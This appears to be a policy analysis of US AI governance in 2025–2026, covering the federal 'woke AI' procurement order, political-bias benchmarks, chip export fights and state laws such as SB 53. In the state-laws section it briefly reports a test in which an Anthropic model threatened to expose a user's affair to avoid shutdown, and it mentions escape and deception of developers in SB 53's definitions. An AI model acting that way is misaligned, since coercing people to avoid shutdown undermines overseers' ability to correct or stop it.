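The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma but gives no comparable example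 from the right.

Trump's complaint had some basis. In 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Vikings and American founders because Google had tried to make its pictures of people more varied. Google apologised and suspended the feature. The order cites this case, without naming Google, as evidence that developers can sacrifice accuracy for a social aim.

ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order acknowledges technical limitations and allows exceptions for national security systems. The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had 120 days to write guidance but took about three weeks longer, finishing on 11 December.

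OMB asked vendors for documents and did not set a test that a model must pass. At a minimum, an agency buying a language model should obtain:

- the vendor's acceptable-use policy;
- a model card or similar document that describes the model, its limits and how the vendor evaluated it;
- guidance for the people who will use it;
- a way for those users to report answers that break the two principles.

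An agency can ask for more when it needs to, including bias test results and information about the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. Vendors do not normally have to hand over a model's weights. The order lets a lab comply partly by disclosing the judgments it has built into its model, which is much easier than proving that the model contains none.

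Contracts must require vendors to comply with the principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to correct the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system. For a product that an agency bought for $1, removal could easily cost more than the lab had earned from it.

A purchasing rule can change how a model behaves, even for users outside government. A lab normally trains one main model and sells it to everybody. It can cheaply give federal users a different system prompt, but training and testing a separate model for them would be expensive. If the lab changes the main model to satisfy the government, its other users get the changed model too. The $200 million contract ceilings were too small to justify much retraining, but a lab hoping for years of federal business might still decide it was worthwhile.

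### Measuring even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias that autumn, after the order and before OMB's guidance. Both had a commercial reason to care about bias even without the order, since a chatbot that half the country distrusts is bad for business. The tests were also the kind of evidence a federal buyer could now request.

OpenAI's October test used about 500 questions on 100 topics. The wording on each topic ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and another model checked the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to actual users showed any political bias. That share is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT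 about nonpolitical things, such as recipes and spreadsheets.

Anthropic's November test gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an argument in favour of a policy and one for an argument against it. A model scored well if it answered both with the same care. Anthropic also published its competitors' scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% and xAI's Grok 4 got 96%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

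The result is more credible because Anthropic did not put itself first, though Claude did the main grading. The test also measures only one of Trump's two principles. When the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that argues both sides equally well is even-handed, but it may mislead the reader about the evidence. A truthful model would treat the two sides differently. These are the cases people argue about, and neither the order nor OMB's guidance gives a clear rule for them.

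In October, David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a long statement, which 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described with some scorn. Amodei cited several studies in which Anthropic's models were not "uniquely politically biased", and listed times the company had supported Trump's policies, including when it praised the Action Plan.

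Anthropic felt obliged to defend Claude's politics to an official even though no agency had rejected Claude for political bias. This is some evidence of state direction, but weaker evidence that the government changed the product, because Anthropic maintained that Claude was already fair.

### Is it censorship?

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, argued a week after the signing that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. It feared that agencies would withhold contracts from companies whose models did not fit the agencies' own definitions of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A company unsure what officials will consider ideological has a reason to avoid anything that might offend, even in the version it sells to the public.

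The administration replies in the order itself, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Trump accepts that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, but argues that as a buyer it has an obligation not to acquire models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Any employer may likewise choose not to use a partisan chatbot.

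The reply is fairly strong legally, since even Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought the government has leeway as a buyer. The order applies only to models that agencies procure, and OMB's guidance lets a lab meet much of the requirement by disclosing what it has done.

The practical worry remains that the order will affect what the public uses, because the government and the public usually use the same model. When Trump signed the order, he urged every American company to help in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", Axios reported. That request covers every product, not only those the government buys, so it does not help his lawyers argue that the order is only about government purchases.

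The principles became more contentious in 2026, when GSA proposed to write them into its contract rules. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), businesses and trade groups were still unhappy with a revised draft. GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. A contractors' association objected that its members often resell or run models made by others, and therefore "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue it.

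Nvidia pointed out that some of the obligations would fall on publishers of open models, who may have no contract with the government and no idea that an agency is using their models. It argued that these publishers could not comply, so the rule would exclude open models from federal contracts. A year earlier, the White House had praised open models in the Action Plan and wanted more people to use them.

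### After the introductory prices

The first offers began to expire in the summer of 2026, and GSA extended some of them while it negotiated. Agencies would soon learn how much they would have to pay to keep using the AI tools, and FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in* warned in August that federal workers had grown used to them.

OpenAI was the first lab to reach a new agreement. According to GSA, it runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and halves the price agencies pay for tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage. There is no minimum order, and OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). OpenAI also extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. It said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT.

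Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount and no minimum spending (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). The administration had apparently cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts in February after a dispute over the company's usage policy (Fortune, 2026). Around 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude, and Anthropic says usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

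Google and xAI still charge almost nothing. Google has extended its offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list whose title reflects the agency's new habit of calling AI "super intelligence", showed these terms on 25 November 2026:

| Lab | Introductory price in 2025 | Price in late November 2026 | Until |
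|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

An agency cannot easily tell from this table what it will pay. Under the old offers, it paid a dollar however much its employees used the tool. Now the bill depends on how much text they put in and get out, and on which model they choose. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites warnings from two research firms, Gartner that such costs are hard to predict and Forrester that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. A percentage discount also protects a buyer less than a fixed price does, because the seller may raise the list price.

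Anthropic estimates in its announcement that its discounts will save the government $1 billion. If the discounts are 40% of the normal price, the government would pay $1.5 billion for $2.5 billion worth of usage. The estimate is a seller's forecast and seems to include state and local governments. But $1.5 billion is more than seven times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon award, which suggests that the $1 offers were meant to win paid government business later.

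GSA says that OneGov's AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. At the old price of $191 a year, ChatGPT for all of them would have cost about $670 million, so GSA's total would buy each employee roughly two subscriptions. Agencies probably would not have bought that much at full price, so the real saving was likely a good deal smaller, though they did get a year of useful software for almost nothing.

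The government kept some bargaining power because it has four main suppliers and agencies can compare models from different companies on USAi, a platform run by GSA. USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a fee plus the cost of usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). An agency that finds its ChatGPT bill too high can still switch to Gemini for 47 cents, if its staff are willing and its systems allow it. Unless GSA gets another extension, the last of the introductory offers will end in March 2027.

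## Whose view prevailed on selling AI chips abroad?

Nvidia got most of what it wanted in 2025, though the government demanded a share of its revenue from China in return, which no lab had asked for. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, reversed that decision in July, and in December agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. In May it also dropped Biden's worldwide rule on chip exports, which suited OpenAI too. Anthropic argued for tighter controls throughout. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments to China, and Congress was close to passing restrictions that Anthropic supported.

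### Why Anthropic and Nvidia disagree

American labs and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all need chips to train models and run them for customers. When Nvidia sells advanced chips to a Chinese developer, it earns revenue but leaves the American labs with a better-equipped competitor. Nvidia worries that Chinese customers who cannot buy its chips will buy from Huawei, which could use the money and experience to compete with Nvidia in other countries.

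The labs may also have to compete with Chinese buyers for supply. Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, and the memory they depend on is scarce, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In autumn 2025, senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

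Anthropic's national-security argument matches its commercial interest, as Nvidia's argument for open markets does for Nvidia, but that doesn't make either argument wrong. The other labs had less reason to join this dispute. Google and OpenAI wanted easier exports to friendly countries, where they hoped to run data centres, and OpenAI relied heavily on Nvidia. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, so it perhaps risked less by annoying Nvidia.

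### The end of the diffusion rule

Biden's three-tier diffusion rule governed who could import advanced chips, how many they could import, where they could install them and how they had to secure them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. On 29 April 2025, Anthropic urged the administration to keep and strengthen the rule (*Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). OpenAI wanted a looser version with the same tiers, and Nvidia opposed the rule outright.

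BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The bureau said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with the dozens of countries in the second tier, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Kharon, a firm that sells compliance data, noted that the industry had made similar criticisms, Nvidia most prominently. But governments in the second tier had also complained about their status, so we can't tell from the similarity whom officials were listening to.

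OpenAI got wider access for friendly countries, but not the system it had proposed. That May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) set out several alternatives to the rule: revising the tiers, loosening controls without a replacement, or making separate deals with individual governments and using chips as leverage in wider negotiations. Carnegie recommended revising the tiers, roughly as OpenAI had proposed, but the administration made separate deals in the Gulf.

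### Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing campus in Abu Dhabi, nine days after BIS dropped the diffusion rule. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Under the rule, the Emirates could have imported only about 50,000 advanced chips over three years by the ordinary route, and a gigawatt campus needs several times as many.

Even without the diffusion rule, Nvidia needed a licence to export advanced chips to the Emirates, because American controls from 2023 were still in force. Officials held back most licences over the summer while they pressed the Emirates to follow through on promised investments in the United States. The first approvals came in the autumn. In November, the Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips to G42, the Emirati company building the campus. These were enough for only a small part of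 the campus.

The government could therefore have stopped the project at any point, yet the Emirates mainly bore the cost of getting its approval. This looks like a deal between two governments from which a lab profited. The deal was also a little awkward for OpenAI, which had talked about democratic principles in March, because the Emirates have no competitive national elections.

### The H20: restricted, released and taxed

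Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on chips for China by cutting its calculating power but keeping its memory fast. Training a model depends mostly on calculating power, while running a finished model depends more on fast memory, because the computer has to fetch the model's weights from memory again and again to write an answer. The H20 was therefore fairly weak for training but very good at running finished models.

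On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quoted a group of critics who wrote that Tencent was already using H20s at a site where it had trained a large model, and that this probably broke American limits on chips in supercomputers.

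Anthropic had asked for this restriction a month earlier. But officials had reportedly been discussing it since January, so it's hard to credit Anthropic with the decision.

The restriction lasted three months. In July, a few days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as leverage in trade talks with China, which had been holding back rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July, objected to the reversal while praising most of the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in August that his instinct was that export controls on chips would not work.

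Also in August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for export licence applications.

The 15% share of H20 sales to China raised very little money. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Even if all those sales had been to China, the share would have come to about $7.5 million.

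### Amodei against Huang

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Huang argued publicly about chip exports. In its spring 2025 campaign for the diffusion rule, Anthropic said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales". A spokesperson added that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (news report reposted by Times of Ahmedabad, 2025), in effect accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture.

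In June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and suggested that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that suggestion an outrageous lie. Nvidia nevertheless agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips.

Amodei still objected to selling advanced chips to China after the investment, and in January 2026 he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That July, when critics accused Anthropic of lobbying against open models, *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026) reported that Amodei felt misunderstood.

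Anthropic has turned out to be right that chips were being smuggled into China. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that, "regretfully", he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

### Would selling keep China dependent?

The administration argued that the United States should want the world, China included, to build on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that China should get enough American chips for its developers to become "addicted", though not the best ones. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to Huawei's. Sales also give Nvidia money to design its next generation of chips, while a ban would leave Huawei with a large protected market.

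Critics reply that Huawei cannot make enough good chips to meet Chinese demand. If so, each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total computing power rather than displacing a Huawei chip. They also doubt that the dependence would last, because China's leaders have made self-sufficiency a national goal. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee on 2 December that Xi Jinping had admitted in April to a shortage of "key core technologies" and was mobilising huge resources to catch up.

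The administration's argument is much stronger for friendly countries, whose governments mostly don't mind depending on American suppliers. China's government clearly objects to that dependence, as it showed when it discouraged purchases of the H20. One can therefore accept the argument for selling chips to the UAE but not to China, which is close to what OpenAI proposed in March 2025.

### The H200

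Six days after Chhabra's testimony, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20 and is good for both training and running models. It is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits. ABC News attributes the easing to Trump's October summit with Xi in South Korea.

The government would take 25% this time, and Trump called the payment a tariff. This version probably has a firmer legal basis than the August deal. The chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing, so the government can charge a tariff when they enter instead of taxing them when they leave.

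The labs' positions and the main decisions compare as follows.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Had asked for it | Wanted strict controls on China, without naming the chip | Against |
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Wanted the rule kept and strengthened | Wanted it loosened, with the tiers kept | For |
| Sales to China allowed again, July and December 2025 | Against | Altman doubted that chip controls would work | For |

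Much of what followed in 2026 became public only in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data. By 11 May, BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

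Despite the approvals, deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. A 25% share for the government would be $600 million. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments.

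### The turn in late 2026

Chinese companies can use AI chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. American export controls did not cover this until 16 November 2026, when BIS closed much of the gap. Its new rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify the end users, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

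The rule came out a few days after Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

Congress went further. Anthropic supported three bills on chips:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
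- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making machines to China.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked Congress to drop all three bills from the annual defence bill. Anthropic left the group over this in September (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). Google, OpenAI and Nvidia are members. The council said its members agreed that the bills would harm American technology, but a trade group's statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google wanted.

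On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve. Congress may therefore adopt the chip policy that Anthropic could not get from the White House.

It is harder to say whether the restrictions will have the effect Anthropic expects. In July 2026, when hardly any H200s had reached China, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Legal H200 sales therefore can't explain its performance. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic attributed Chinese labs' progress partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.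 Chip export controls do little to stop distillation directly.

### State direction of chip makers

The best evidence that the government directed companies in 2025 comes from chip makers. In early August, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his ties to Chinese companies. About two weeks later, the government took a stake of roughly 10% in Intel. It paid for the stake with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already been awarded or promised, and had expected to receive without giving up any shares. Trump's officials also made Nvidia pay for licences that companies had previously obtained for free. Both companies complied with the officials' demands, and refusing could have seriously harmed them.

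Neither case involved the five frontier labs. None of them sells AI chips to China, and the government took no stake in any of them in 2025. The administration also exempted chips for American data centres from its new tariff, which spared the labs and their suppliers a large bill. Intel's case could have made a lab worry about its own future, but that would count as state direction only if the lab changed its plans as a result.

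In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*. Anthropic had spent years asking the government to use export controls more firmly. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in October that such controls could keep AI labs in line.

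### Capture by a chip maker?

If any company captured export policy, it was Nvidia. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of that report, adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. While Huang was out of his job, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits by putting national security at risk and asked "why our government let him do that".

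Daniel Carpenter's standard for capture also requires a shift away from the public interest. Such a shift is easier to discuss for chip sales than for the AI Action Plan, because both sides say they want to keep America's lead over China. They disagree about whether selling chips helps or harms that lead, which evidence could in principle settle.

The case is weaker on whether Nvidia caused the administration's decisions. Nvidia wanted the Chinese market throughout, but the administration's decisions also followed its dealings with Beijing. The administration allowed H20 sales during trade talks and H200 sales after a summit. When Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government captured by Nvidia would also probably not have restricted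 the H20 in the first place, taken a quarter of the H200 revenue, or approved only a quarter of the chips requested.

Nvidia clearly had more influence over these decisions than Anthropic did. From the record, I think Huang persuaded Trump, who already wanted something to trade with Xi and who charged Nvidia in return.

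## Why did the labs and the White House clash over state AI laws?

Most of the frontier labs agreed with the White House that a single national rule should replace state AI laws. The White House clashed mainly with Anthropic, which opposed a ban on state laws while Congress had no replacement for them, and endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate rejected such a ban 99 to 1. Trump tried an executive order instead in December, but it had achieved little by late 2026.

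### What the states were doing

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so state legislatures wrote their own. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* counts hundreds of them by October 2026, in four broad groups:

- safety and transparency rules for the developers of the most powerful models, as in California, New York and Illinois;
- rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, of which Colorado's law of 2024 was the best known;
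- limits on deepfakes in elections, some of which have run into trouble over free speech;
- bans on particular harms, such as AI-generated sexual images and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

Only the safety and transparency rules are aimed specifically at frontier labs, but a ban on state AI laws would have applied to all four groups. So a senator with no opinion about frontier models could still object to losing a law that protected children from chatbots.

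In 2025, House Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Preemption normally replaces state rules with a federal one, but the moratorium would not have created a federal rule. It would have exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, such as fraud laws, and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

### The case for each side

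A lab can't sensibly train a different frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Complying with fifty sets of rules also adds legal costs. Some of the risks are matters of national security, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise and access that no state can fully match.

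California's legislators accepted a version of this argument within their own state. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The case for letting states act starts with Congress's poor record on AI legislation. If Congress passes a law, it can override state laws then. Until it does, state laws provide some protection and show which rules work. They also give companies a reason to want a federal law. A lab already exempt from state regulation for ten years would have little to gain from a national standard and would probably lobby less hard for one.

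Anthropic accepted most of the case for a national rule. It disagreed with the White House about what should happen in the meantime.

### The moratorium in Congress

House Republicans put the moratorium into Trump's budget bill in May 2025. This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 votes usually needed to overcome a filibuster. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

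Everything in a budget reconciliation bill must be mainly about federal money, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition on broadband funding. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws, but it would risk losing the money.

Republican governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected. The key figure in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions would not have covered a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase open to legal dispute. Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day. Early on 1 July, the Senate approved her amendment to remove the moratorium,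 with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it. Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The White House also wanted the rest of the budget bill far more than the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

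### Where the labs stood

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* article on 5 June. He began by describing a test in which one of Anthropic's models had threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He called a ten-year ban "too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so fast. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead, requiring frontier developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and how they address those risks. Such a standard could then supersede state laws.

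Amodei also proposed preempting state AI laws, but together with a federal rule. The White House was willing to have preemption first and leave the rule for later.

The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws. Elon Musk of xAI loudly attacked the budget bill in June, but he objected to its cost rather than the moratorium.

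With no federal rule in sight after the vote, OpenAI turned to the states, above all California, as the quicker way to get consistent rules, according to PYMNTS.

### SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53 by the state senator Scott Wiener, and then appointed a group of experts to suggest something better, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener based much of SB 53 on their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

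The law mostly requires disclosure. It does not tell a lab which tests to run or forbid it to release a model. Its central concept is "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

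A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is a hundred trillion trillion calculations. Its obligations depend on the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous year.

| Duty | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
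| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

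These are modest demands. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and did a few million dollars of damage, the developer might not have to report it.

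Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It repeated that it would prefer a federal law but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It acknowledged that the bill would require what it and several other labs already did voluntarily, but argued that this was worth doing because competition might otherwise tempt labs to cut back on safety work. Anthropic had been less sure about SB 1047, an earlier bill. Amodei said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date.

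OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In its 11 August *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, the company asked California to treat a lab as compliant if the lab had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI noted that it had already committed to both (OpenAI, 2025). Under this proposal, it would therefore have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

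California gave OpenAI a small part of what it had asked for. The state's emergency office may accept a federal rule in place of California's incident-reporting rule, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict. The law doesn't accept the European code as a substitute, and it allows no substitute for the safety framework. OpenAI still welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, calling it a path towards harmony with federal policy.

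Meta called SB 53 a positive step. Google's own view is less clear. TechNet, a lobbying group that includes Google and Meta, opposed the bill, but trade groups often take positions that their members would rather not take themselves.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its legislature had passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, and negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act applies to roughly the same companies but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The two laws differ somewhat, but a lab that prepares for New York's deadline will easily meet California's.

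### The October quarrel

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, set off the quarrel with an essay on 13 October 2025. He compared himself to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at today's AI, he wrote, find a real and mysterious creature. He described himself as both optimistic about what the technology could do and deeply afraid of it. The essay was mostly about that fear and the need to listen to the public, and did not campaign for a particular bill.

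Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

Clark called the attack perplexing and said that talking to start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and made it more supportive of a federal standard. He offered to work with Sacks on one. Sacks was not satisfied and followed up with his charge about "Woke AI".

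On 20 October LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman wrote that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". His support also had drawbacks for the company, because he was a major Democratic donor and a member of Microsoft's board. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman for funding legal campaigns against Trump, and the disagreement about compliance costs became even more partisan.

Much of Amodei's statement the following day was about Anthropic's good relations with the administration, but he also answered the charge about start-ups. He pointed out that SB 53's main duties fell only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies. He added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers.

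### Would SB 53 hurt start-ups?

Sacks had a better argument than his tone suggested. Legal compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small companies more than large ones. If following each state's AI laws cost a company $50,000 a year, complying in all fifty would cost $2.5 million. Anthropic, with sales running at about $7 billion a year, could easily afford that, but it could put a company with twenty employees out of business.

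Exemptions can also shrink. SB 53 itself says that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It also requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. In its endorsement, Anthropic called SB 53 a foundation to build on, and asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators with the power to update the rules. A founder in 2025 could therefore reasonably have expected the rules to get stricter. A company that already has a safety framework and staff to maintain it loses little when the law requires one.

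But SB 53 is a bad example of what Sacks was complaining about. Few start-ups can train a model with 10^26 operations, the law's threshold. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of the time, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. Reaching the threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but not enough for a typical start-up to afford it.

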